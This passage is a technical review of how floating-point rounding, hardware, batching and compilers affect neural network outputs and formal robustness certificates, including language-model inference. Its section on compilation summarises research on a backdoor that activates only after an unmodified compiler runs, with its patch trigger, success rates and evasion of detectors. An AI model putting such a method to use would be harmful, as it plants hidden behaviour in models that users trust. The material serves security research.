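Networks without backdoors also give different outputs on different processors, though the differences are far smaller. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, describe a picture that two Intel processors label "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011, while an AMD processor labels it "coat" with a confidence of 0.49999996. Such pictures come from a deliberate search. On an ordinary picture, all three processors gave the label "shirt", and their confidence differed only in the eighth decimal place.

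In their main experiment, Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers on 75 combinations of hardware. The same network, given the same input, produced up to 26 different output vectors. On the 64 platforms without a GPU, each machine always reproduced its own result, but results differed between machines. The number of values a processor handles per instruction and the number of cores sharing the work both determine how a long sum is split into partial sums.

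On the 11 platforms with a GPU, 39 of 99 outputs were not reproducible even on the same machine. TensorFlow times several convolution algorithms before the first run and keeps the fastest. The timings depend on what else the machine is doing, so the selected algorithm changes. In 33 sessions on one GPU, TensorFlow selected six different sequences of algorithms, which led to four different results. A setting for deterministic operation exists, but it does not make results match across GPUs, because different GPUs support different sets of algorithms.

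These differences rarely change the label of a natural image, but an attacker can look for inputs where they do. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD describes "Chimera examples", inputs crafted so that the predicted class depends only on which mathematical library runs the network.

The order of addition can also vary within a single routine. Some GPU routines add each partial result as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied this with a linear classifier of 1,000 inputs in double precision. They moved a point away from the decision boundary in tiny steps and ran the classifier 1,000 times at each step. The wrong class stopped appearing at a distance of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. When they simulated all the orders that could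 matter, it kept appearing up to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. Beyond that distance no order could change the class, but closer to the boundary a point could be classified correctly in all 1,000 runs and still be misclassified under another order.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues also tested graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, and use routines of this kind by default. On unaltered inputs, the worst orders of addition they could find reduced the average number of correct answers from 405 to 402 out of 500. On inputs altered by an attacker, they report that standard tests can overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%. Running a second program on the same GPU changed the order of addition, as did dividing the GPU among several users. Both practices are common in rented data centres, and customers may not know about them.

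### Language models and the other users' requests

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible token. At "temperature 0", the software always picks the token with the highest score, so in theory the same prompt always gets the same answer.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had run the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a model with 235 billion parameters. The runs produced 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

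Thinking Machines Lab traced different answers to the same request to the size of the batch in which a server processes users' requests together, which depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each core of the GPU can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, many cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds the parts afterwards. This changes the order of addition and therefore the last digits of the scores. The usual explanation had been that the parts of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order, but a language model normally runs without any routine that adds results as they arrive, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests twice returns exactly the same answers.

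This is more awkward for verification than a difference between chips, because the output on such a server depends on other users' requests as well as the user's own input. A proof "for every input x" would also have to hold for every possible batch containing x.

The number format strongly affects how much a model's answers vary between environments. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran several models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One was a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps. On a set of mathematics problems, its answers differed between configurations for more than 90% of the problems in bfloat16, the usual format for language models, but for only 2.2% in single precision. On a competition with 30 problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy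 across configurations was 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in single precision.

Language models are so sensitive because every token is a classification with its own margin. Yuan and colleagues found that the gap between the two most likely tokens is often very small in reasoning models. An answer can contain several thousand tokens, and a single narrow margin is enough to change the rest of the text. By contrast, image classifiers make one decision per image, usually with a wide margin.

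### Kernels that ignore the batch

Thinking Machines Lab proposes making every kernel *batch-invariant*, which means that the order of addition for one request never depends on the rest of the batch. For matrix multiplication, the simplest way is to use one fixed scheme for all batch sizes, even where another would be faster. Attention is harder because its sums cover all the preceding text and are too long for one core. Standard software sets the number of pieces according to need and divides the text evenly, for example 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of a piece instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

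With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Reproducible results also make it possible to detect a faulty chip by repeating its work on another one.

Reported slowdowns vary widely. Thinking Machines Lab lost about 20% of its speed on matrix multiplication, and a complete test with 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26 with lightly optimised kernels. The company paper *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more latency with specially written kernels on one generation of GPU. In a test from *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when one of eleven requests handled together needed a reproducible answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. Making every kernel batch-invariant may be unnecessary. The system in *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast kernels and pads the batches so that their shapes are always suitable, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput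 than batch-invariant kernels.

Widely used server programs now offer such modes. SGLang's developers adopted the approach within weeks, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). But other things vary besides batch size. A server may also split a long prompt into chunks, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores of two models under such changes, using the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM. With Llama 3.1, three of the four configurations gave identical bits in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3, all four configurations had mismatches for every kind of change, including batch size. In one of them, only 193 of 296 comparisons between different batches matched.

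Qin and colleagues therefore wrote a new server program, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that, for a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and random seed receive identical bits at every position that both reach. One part of the proof shows that scheduling and stored results never change what a kernel receives for a given request. The other shows that each kernel carries out the same operations in the same order for that request, whatever else is in the batch. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, though more slowly than the ordinary modes of both programs. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work as expected, and it covers only a single GPU.

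### From a fixed order to a known one

Szász and colleagues conclude that practically sound verifiers will have to make strong assumptions about the environment, because the problem otherwise takes too much computation. Their main example is an environment with one fixed order of operations, where bound propagation is practically sound if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. The work on language models suggests that a fixed order is a realistic assumption, although enforcing it reduces a server's speed by anywhere from a few percent to about half.

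However, a fixed order alone does not help a verifier much. It reduces r(x; E) to a single result, but verification still requires knowing how the program computes that result. Determinism also does not guarantee correctness. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition.

On modern GPUs, a verifier lacks some of the information it needs. Most matrix multiplications run on tensor cores, units that differ between generations of chips and whose internal rounding NVIDIA does not document. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested seven matrix multiplications in single precision on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. With NVIDIA's own library, none of the seven gave identical bits on all three. They then wrote kernels that avoid tensor cores, use only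 operations with standardised rounding, and derive the order of addition from the size of the matrices alone. These kernels gave identical bits in all seven cases and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier method by Yuan and colleagues, which computes in single precision but leaves the order of addition to NVIDIA's library. A verifier could in principle follow such a kernel step by step, but so far the kernels cover only the linear layers. Attention and several smaller operations still use ordinary code.

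Somebody also has to make sure that the network keeps running in the environment the proof assumes. The guarantee for Vosti does not extend to another GPU or another version of the compiler, and a compiler may reorder operations by itself. The input can also change unnoticed. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the answers differed between GPUs for this reason alone.

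A verifier could instead allow for every order, with an error bound like the one for sums above. This assumes only that the number format is known and that each operation rounds correctly. Szász and colleagues do not test this option, though they describe a deterministic environment as a great advantage rather than a requirement. Such a bound might lose few certificates for an image classifier in single precision, whose margins usually far exceed the rounding errors. It is much less promising for a language model in bfloat16. The scores of the two leading tokens often differ by less than the rounding errors, and the bound could not then certify which token comes next.

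## What does it cost to prove a property of the floating-point network?

A verifier can allow for every order of addition by using a bound on how far rounding can move the network's output. It must subtract this bound from every margin, so it rejects some inputs that a real-arithmetic verifier would certify. Methods that follow the program exactly avoid this loss, but so far they work only on very small networks.

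### The rounding error of one sum

Each neuron computes a sum of n products of weights and inputs, w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ. Every product goes through one rounding when the program forms it, and through at most n − 1 more as the program adds up the terms, whatever the order. Each rounding changes it by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is the unit roundoff. If n·u is below 1, n such factors change a term by at most the fraction n·u/(1 − n·u). This gives the standard bound:

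|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ n·u/(1 − n·u) · (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|)

For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, the fraction depends heavily on the number format:

| Format | n·u | n·u/(1 − n·u) |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Single precision | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Half precision | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| bfloat16 | 3.9 | no bound |

In half precision, the error could be almost as large as the sum of the terms' absolute values. Murray uses the slightly tighter fraction (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, which is defined for every n, but for 1,000 terms in bfloat16 it is about 48, which is useless. These figures assume the worst case, in which every rounding errs in the same direction. In practice, errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

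The table assumes that the program keeps its running total in the same format as the inputs. But chips often store weights and inputs in 16 bits and add up the products in single precision. A product of two half-precision numbers has at most 22 significant binary digits, and a product of two bfloat16 numbers at most 16. Both fit into the 24 digits of single precision, so the products are exact except at extreme values. Adding in single precision lowers the fraction for 1,000 terms to about 6 × 10⁻⁵, and rounding the total back to 16 bits adds a relative error of at most 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ in half precision or 3.9 × 10⁻³ in bfloat16. For half precision, the whole bound is then more than a thousand times smaller than the one in the table. No certifier described here uses this smaller bound yet. Murray leaves it to future work, and it would require knowing how the chip's matrix units round internally.

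The same formula in the same format can give different results depending on when rounding happens. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) gives the example of multiplying 1 + 2⁻⁹ by 1 − 2⁻⁹ and subtracting 1 in a custom 24-bit format with 16 significant bits. The exact product is 1 − 2⁻¹⁸. A program that rounds the product before subtracting gets 1, so its final answer is 0. Many chips have a fused multiply-add instruction, which rounds only once, after the subtraction, and gives the correct answer, −2⁻¹⁸.

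FloatLib is a library of floating-point arithmetic for Lean, a programming language with computer-checked proofs. It covers the standard formats and lets users define their own. Each operation has a machine-checked proof that its fast implementation returns exactly what the specification requires, including for infinities and signed zeros. Other theorems bound the rounding error, and proofs about short formats can use them. The library does its arithmetic in software, so a proof about a network on a chip would still have to assume that the chip follows the same specification.

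### Adding rounding to the Lipschitz check

The Lipschitz check certifies an input x if its margin exceeds L·ε. Increasing L cannot account for rounding error. For example, a single-precision program that adds 2^24 to its input returns 16,777,216 for the input 1, because the exact sum is halfway between two representable numbers and the rule for ties selects the lower one. For the next larger input, about 1.00000012, it returns 16,777,218. The outputs differ by almost 17 million times as much as the inputs, although the exact function has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

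Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic network and treats rounding separately. Let m̂(x) be the margin that the program produces at x. Let E(x) bound its rounding error at x, and let E(ball) bound the rounding error at every input within distance ε of x. The argument has three steps:

1. The exact margin at x is at least m̂(x) − E(x).
2. The exact margin at any x′ in the ball is lower by at most L·ε.
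3. The program's margin at x′ is lower than the exact one by at most E(ball).

The program's margin therefore stays positive throughout the ball if

m̂(x) > L·ε + E(x) + E(ball)

To compute the two error bounds, the certifier goes through the network layer by layer and keeps two numbers. R is the greatest length that the exact vector entering the layer can have, and D is the greatest distance between this vector and the one the program computes. For the ball, R starts at ‖x‖ + ε, and D starts at 0 because the program receives its input exactly. A layer with n inputs, weight matrix W and biases b changes them as follows, leaving out a minute term for results very close to zero:

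new R = ‖W‖·R + ‖b‖

new D = (‖W‖ + κ·‖|W|‖)·D + κ·‖|W|‖·R + u·‖b‖

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, |W| is W with its minus signs removed, and κ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, or roughly (n + 1)·u. In the second formula, the part containing the old D is earlier error passing through the layer, and the rest is new rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers in the layer. The ReLU adds no rounding error because it either keeps a number or replaces it with zero.

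These formulas fail if a number exceeds the largest value of the format and becomes infinite. The certifier rules out this overflow for the whole ball by bounding the largest product and the largest sum in each layer. The check for each layer uses D from the previous layer, and D for the current layer is valid only if the check passes, so the certifier alternates between checking for overflow and computing D.

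A stretching factor that is too small would also make the certificate unsound. Simple formulas that are always large enough overestimate each hidden layer's factor by 4 to 16 times on Murray's networks. Over all the layers, these overestimates multiply to between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, so the certifier would reject every image. The earlier certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray avoided this with exact fractions, but took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray now multiplies the transpose of the matrix by the matrix in double precision, repeats this on the result, and keeps track of the rounding errors. Each step squares the stretching factor. After twelve steps he applies the simple formula and takes the 4,096th root, which reduces the overestimate to less than 0.1%. This takes 19.5 seconds for the whole CIFAR-10 network, and certifying each image then takes a few milliseconds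 on a laptop.

### How many certificates are lost?

Murray tested the method on six networks with between 216,000 and about 4.2 million parameters. Three are the image networks from his earlier experiments, one classifies particle-collision data (HIGGS), and two classify handwritten characters (EMNIST, with 62 or 47 classes). The last three columns show the percentage of test inputs that are both certified and correctly classified.

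| Network | Correctly classified | Real arithmetic | Single precision | Single precision, with measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 71.91 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 83.07 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 83.59 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

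The loss is small on five networks, but on CIFAR-10 it exceeds half of all certificates. Murray attributes this to the task rather than network size, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage point. The rounding bound grows with the norm of the input vector, while L·ε grows with the radius. The starting value of R is 207 times the radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times on EMNIST. As a result, the average rounding bound is slightly larger than the average L·ε on CIFAR-10, but only 8% of the average L·ε on EMNIST. The comparison is imperfect because a CIFAR-10 image also has more values than an EMNIST image (3,072 compared with 784), which makes κ about four times as large in the first layer.

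Network size also affects the loss in certified inputs, though less. When Murray widened the layers of the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points.

Much of the loss arises because the bounds are pessimistic, and measurement can recover part of it. Murray runs the network a second time in double precision, whose rounding errors are negligible and easy to bound. The difference between the two runs shows how large the rounding error at x is. The second run also gives the lengths of the vectors inside the network, which are usually far smaller than R allows. On CIFAR-10, these measurements recover a little over half of the loss. Murray intends the method for evaluations before deployment, when extra runs are acceptable.

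The certificate holds for any order of addition, even though it uses measurements. The measurements only help to bound the margin and the vector lengths of the real-arithmetic network, which do not depend on the order, and the bound for the rest of the ball allows for any order. Szász and colleagues did not test this option, but it looks practical for dense networks in single precision. It assumes that each neuron computes an ordinary sum of products. The fast Winograd routine that did worst in Jia and Rinard's experiments computes different sums, so it would need its own bound.

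The method loses no certificates in double precision, but in half precision it certifies nothing on any network. The first layer of the MNIST network has 784 inputs, so its worst-case error is almost half the sum of the absolute products, and later layers amplify that error. For the CIFAR-10 network, n·u is 1.5, so the certifier does not start.

The theory behind these results has been checked more thoroughly than the program that produced the figures. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory from the error bounds to the final certificate, taking ten standard properties of matrix norms as axioms. The figures come from a separate, unverified certifier of about 2,000 lines of Python. Murray validated its real-arithmetic part against the verified certifier, whose outputs it reproduces exactly on the three image networks, and audited the rest. The Rocq proof also assumes that terms are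 added in order, from first to last. Rocq has not checked the textbook result that extends the proof to every order of addition, or the extension to software such as TensorFlow, which in single precision replaces extremely small results with zero.

### When the verifier follows every product

The ERAN toolkit from ETH Zurich accounts for rounding differently. Its fastest component, GPUPoly, bounds each neuron by linear expressions in the neurons of earlier layers, then substitutes these expressions backwards until the bounds depend only on the input. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPUPoly, reports a 34.5-millisecond proof for a network with 34 layers and about a million neurons.

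GPUPoly performs these substitutions in interval arithmetic. According to Murray, who examined the code, it also widens every product by one step of the number format in each direction to allow for rounding in the network. GPUPoly has double-precision and single-precision versions, each meant to certify a network that runs in the same precision.

Murray ran GPUPoly on his five image networks. The double-precision version lost no certified images to rounding, but the single-precision version lost nearly all of them on four of the networks. This is partly because the verifier's own intervals grow too fast when it computes in single precision. Murray therefore built a more generous version, which computes in double precision but widens each product by the rounding error of single precision. This version is not sound, because it does not fully account for the rounding of additions. A sound version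 could only do worse. The figures are again percentages of images both certified and correctly classified.

| Network | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | Single precision, generous version | Single precision, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

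Murray's method does better than GPUPoly on every network except MNIST, where it is slightly behind. It adds a single allowance for rounding to the final margin, while GPUPoly adds one at every product, and these accumulate during the substitutions. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly's more precise analysis certifies more images than Murray's method in real arithmetic, but fewer once rounding is included.

The comparison favours GPUPoly in one respect, because it only had to certify a box that fits inside Murray's ball. But all the networks had been trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which helps Murray's method because it needs them.

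Müller and colleagues also state that GPUPoly covers every order of addition, and Murray assumes it does. The widening Murray describes does not seem enough to guarantee this. Suppose the verifier adds four products equal to 1 and then one equal to 2^24, all in single precision. With every product widened and every sum rounded down, its lower bound is 16,777,218. A program that starts with 2^24 returns 16,777,216, which is below that bound. This agrees with the negative result of Szász and colleagues for tools that widen their intervals at every step.

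### Solvers and program verifiers

Jin and colleagues prove that their repair, rounded interval arithmetic, works for any certificate calculated in steps that have sound interval versions. But the repair covers only the verifier's own rounding. Murray notes that the network verifier PyRAT uses the same technique.

A constraint solver can account for the network's own rounding if its constraints allow each computed value to lie anywhere in an interval that contains the rounded result. FMIPVerify, a tool that Yang and colleagues published in 2024, does this with mixed-integer linear programming. This approach limits the size of the networks it can verify. Murray reports that FMIPVerify's test networks take MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and are about a tenth as large as his own.

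The most direct approach, which Cordeiro and colleagues regard as the ideal, is to verify the program itself. If a tool translates the network into C, the code specifies the order of operations. General-purpose program verifiers can then search for an input that violates the property, using the exact rules of floating-point arithmetic.

This can reveal errors that are invisible in real arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use instead of the ReLU:

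SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|)

In real arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In single precision, 15 gives 0.9375, but 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994.

Manino and colleagues tested eight program verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. About half of the properties being checked hold. Where possible, they made sure they knew the right answer in advance, for example by trying every single-precision input of a function with one variable. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

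| Verifier | Correct answers | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the questions correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. Most of the errors were false alarms, which waste time but do not create a false sense of safety. Only PeSCo reported proofs of false properties. Many errors came from functions such as the exponential, whose rounding the C language does not specify. Adding explicit code for these functions removed nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's false alarms on the affected programs.

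Network size is the larger problem. The average tool solved 42% of the questions about single layers with two to ten values, but fewer than 10% in every category of complete networks. Among the networks with a known Lipschitz constant, ESBMC proved properties only for those with layers four neurons wide and fewer than 80 parameters. It found some counterexamples for wider networks. The benchmark also includes small control networks from the annual verification competition, with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 problems about these networks, and the other seven tools solved none.

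Progress has been uneven. The 2024 version of ESBMC, which all the researchers help to develop, gave 162 correct answers. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

When Manino and colleagues translated the competition's networks into C, they checked whether known counterexamples still worked. They reproduced a violation for 206 of 208 refuted properties. They had no comparable way to check the proofs, so they assumed that properties the competition tools had proved in real arithmetic also hold in C.

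### Networks that compute with integers

Small devices often run quantized networks, which replace the weights and the values between layers with integers of a few bits, typically eight. Each integer stands for a multiple of a fixed step. Integer addition is exact if the total fits in the available bits, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result, and two correct chips should give identical results. Layers still round when they reduce their totals to a few bits, but the rounding follows a simple rule that a verifier can reproduce exactly.

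A proof about the original network does not carry over, because the rounding steps are large. The small network from the beginning chooses class A for every x between −0.1 and 0.4, but its two classes tie at 0.5. If the program rounds x to multiples of 0.5, an input of 0.4 becomes 0.5 and produces a tie. More bits make the steps smaller, but that does not necessarily help. With a step of 1, every permitted input becomes 0 and A wins easily. With a step of 0.25, 0.4 still becomes 0.5 and the classes tie, while with a step of 0.125 it becomes 0.375 and A wins. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in 2020 that real classifiers can also be robust with one number of bits, not robust with more, and robust again with more still.

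They therefore verified the integer computation itself. Their method describes every bit of the network in a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether such a formula can be satisfied. This is exact but slow. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, proposed three improvements to the method and proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard if the property is also a formula about bits. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It is probably harder than NP-complete problems such as verifying a ReLU network in real arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) notes that deciding whether a formula about bits can be satisfied is only NP-complete, so the difficulty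 does not come from the property alone.

The hardness result has limited practical importance because it depends on letting the number of bits grow exponentially with the length of the problem's description. In an 8-bit network, a counterexample is a short list of small integers, and anyone can check it by running the network once, so the problem is in NP, like its real-arithmetic counterpart.

Later work has tried to solve the problem faster. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) applies program verification techniques, and *QVIP* (2022) turns the problem into integer linear constraints, for which mature commercial solvers exist. QVIP was about a hundred times faster than the earlier SMT methods, but the test networks were still small classifiers for MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Other research bounds the difference between a network and its quantized version,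 which would allow a proof about the original to apply to the quantized version. Murray points out that this research treats both networks as if they ran in real arithmetic.

Exact integer verification also doesn't cover many quantized language models. These models store only their weights as integers and convert them back to a 16-bit floating-point format before multiplying, so their sums still have rounding errors.

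## Does compilation preserve what was proved?

The rounding bounds above assume that the program computes the same sums as the network the verifier analysed. But an exporter and a compiler both rewrite the network before it runs. Both should preserve the function the network computes on real numbers, though they rarely come with a proof that they do. The compiler usually changes the rounding as well.

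### What changes on the way to the chip

| Step | Result | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Export from the framework | A graph of operations, usually in ONNX | Parts of the program that the exporter did not record; conventions for padding, masks and data layout |
| Graph optimisation by the compiler | A smaller graph | Operations merge, and the compiler computes new weights for them |
| Code generation by the compiler | Kernels for one type of chip | The order of additions and the precision of intermediate results |

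A network written in a framework such as PyTorch is an ordinary program that can contain branches and loops. Many exporters run it once on a sample input and record the operations as a graph. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, warn that this graph may contain only the path the program took in that run. Suppose a program brightens dark images before classifying them. If the sample image is bright, the graph lacks the brightening step, and a verifier can prove a property that holds for the graph but not for the program.

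A graph with all the right operations can still be ambiguous. ONNX has no formal semantics, so nobody can prove that an exporter or a runtime follows it correctly. It also exists in several versions, and each file must specify which version of the operations it uses. George and colleagues list typical errors at this boundary, such as mismatched conventions for padding the edges of an image, or a network exported in training mode. A certificate for a network with the wrong padding is still valid, but it applies to a different network from the one the developer intended.

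A *deep learning compiler* then turns the graph into fast code for a particular chip. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides the compiler's work into two stages. The first rewrites the graph without regard to the chip. Its most important technique is operator fusion, which merges neighbouring operations so that the chip accesses its memory less often. The second stage translates each operation into machine code and rearranges loops so that many calculations run in parallel.

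Chen and colleagues illustrate fusion with a network of two operations. The first multiplies the input by 0.1 and adds 0.3. The second subtracts 0.1 and divides by the square root of 1. The compiler TVM merges them into a single operation:

((0.1·x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 → 0.1·x + 0.2

The two formulas are equal in real arithmetic but not in floating point. If the compiler calculates the new constant in single precision, 0.3 − 0.1 gives about 0.20000002. For x = 2, the original program returns 0.40000001 and the compiled one 0.40000004.

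The compiled network has a constant that the original does not contain, so this changes more than the order of addition. Murray's rounding bound covers every order in which a program might add a given set of terms, but it does not automatically cover a program that adds different terms. A verifier would have to analyse the graph after fusion or add an allowance for the change.

### How equal is a compiled network?

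Chen and colleagues define three ways in which a compiled network C can be equivalent to the original M:

1. *Semantic equivalence*: C and M give exactly the same scores for every possible input.
2. *Decision equivalence*: C and M choose the same class for every possible input, though their scores may differ.
3. *Observable decision equivalence*: C and M choose the same class for every input in a finite sample.

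With either of the first two, a robustness certificate for M would also hold for C. The third would not be enough, because the certificate covers every input in a ball and a sample includes only a few of them.

To see which kind of equivalence current compilers achieve, Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with PyTorch's own compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, each for a CPU and a GPU. They compared the outputs before and after compilation on 100 random test images. The outputs differed in all 18 combinations, so none was semantically equivalent. The largest deviation in each combination was between about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶. A deviation of 10⁻¹² is surprisingly small for single precision, where numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so 10⁻⁶ is the safer guide. No image changed class, which establishes only the third kind of equivalence.

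A certificate can hold without full decision equivalence, however. If compilation changes each score by at most δ throughout the ball, it changes each margin by at most 2δ, so the certificate still holds if the smallest margin in the ball exceeds 2δ. With deviations of around 10⁻⁶, most certificates for ordinary networks should easily meet this condition. But Chen and colleagues measured the deviation on a sample, and a proof needs an upper limit for every input in the ball. A network built by an adversary can have a small deviation on every image in the sample and a huge one elsewhere.

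### A backdoor that compilation switches on

Chen and colleagues showed that a network can behave normally until somebody compiles it. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a network. A user downloads it, tests it, scans it for backdoors and then compiles it with an official, unmodified compiler. The compiled network assigns the attacker's chosen class to any image with a certain small patch in the corner.

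This backdoor works on the same principle as the environment backdoors of Szász and colleagues. It uses the tiny numerical difference between the original and the compiled network, and the rest of the network amplifies the effect. The backdoor activates only if the patch is present and the network has been compiled.

The following results, in percent, are for PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. The second and third columns show how often an image with the patch received the attacker's class. The last two show accuracy on ordinary images after compilation.

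| Network and dataset | Patch works before compilation | Patch works after compilation | Accuracy with backdoor | Accuracy of a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 10.80 | 100.00 | 87.65 | 88.61 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 9.96 | 100.00 | 90.09 | 93.04 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 1.26 | 100.00 | 76.13 | 77.58 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 1.02 | 99.98 | 72.71 | 73.26 |
| ResNet34, TinyImageNet | 0.71 | 99.90 | 65.50 | 67.12 |
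| ResNeXt29, TinyImageNet | 0.89 | 96.65 | 63.64 | 65.66 |

Before compilation, the patch led to the attacker's class about as often as chance. After compilation, its success rate was between 96.6% and 100% over all 36 combinations of network, compiler and processor, slightly less than the 100% in the paper's abstract. The original and compiled versions agreed on at least 99.9% of ordinary test images, so a user who compared them would see almost no difference. Four backdoor detectors, applied before compilation, gave these networks roughly the same scores as clean ones. The method also worked 99% of the time on two language models that classify text.

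Testing the network with a different compiler may not reveal the backdoor either. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues designed the backdoor to work only with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. It worked on 99.79% of images in that setting, but at chance level in the other five. Training the network a little further weakens the backdoor but doesn't always remove it. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the success rate fell from 100% to 24% and 18%, compared with 10% for a clean network.

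Chen and colleagues tested backdoor detectors, not formal verifiers. But verifiers also usually analyse the network before compilation, so they too would miss the compiler's changes. The attacker must control the network's training and know or guess the user's compiler. That is realistic for networks from public platforms, because the main compilers are also public.

### Are popular models already affected?

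Chen and colleagues also searched untampered networks for inputs that are classified differently after compilation. They took the 100 most downloaded models in their category on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and compiled each with PyTorch's compiler. They adjusted each of 100 ordinary photographs until the model's two highest scores were almost equal, then checked whether the compiled model assigned a different class from the original. If it did, they replaced as many unimportant pixels as possible with random values and called the remaining pixels a "natural trigger". They found triggers for 31 of the 100 models.

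One objection is that any tiny numerical change can reverse the order of two almost equal scores. Schlögl and colleagues found their shirt-or-coat picture by a similar search. To show that compilers pose a special risk, a study would have to compare compilation with an equally small change from another source, such as a different GPU or batch size. Chen and colleagues report no such comparison in the main text. Their follow-up also fits the objection, because after further training they still found between 88 and 126 triggers per 1,000 starting images on three smaller networks. Further training moves the boundary between two classes but doesn't remove it, and inputs close to it remain easy to find.

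The triggers' persistence is harder to explain this way. Chen and colleagues kept a trigger only if it still worked in at least 80% of cases when the other pixels were random. In one example, 25,373 pixels were random, about half of a standard 224 × 224 image. Such a large change should separate two nearly equal scores by far more than a compiler's rounding error. Either these pixels barely affect the two scores, or something other than an ordinary near-tie is involved. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

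The 31 models are therefore weak evidence that compilers create backdoors by accident. They also don't cast doubt on certificates with a reasonable margin, because such certificates rule out near-ties throughout the ball. The deliberate backdoors are more serious.

### When the compiler is wrong

Compilers change rounding in normal operation, but they also have bugs. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a compiler bug that affected Anthropic's Claude language models in August and September 2025.

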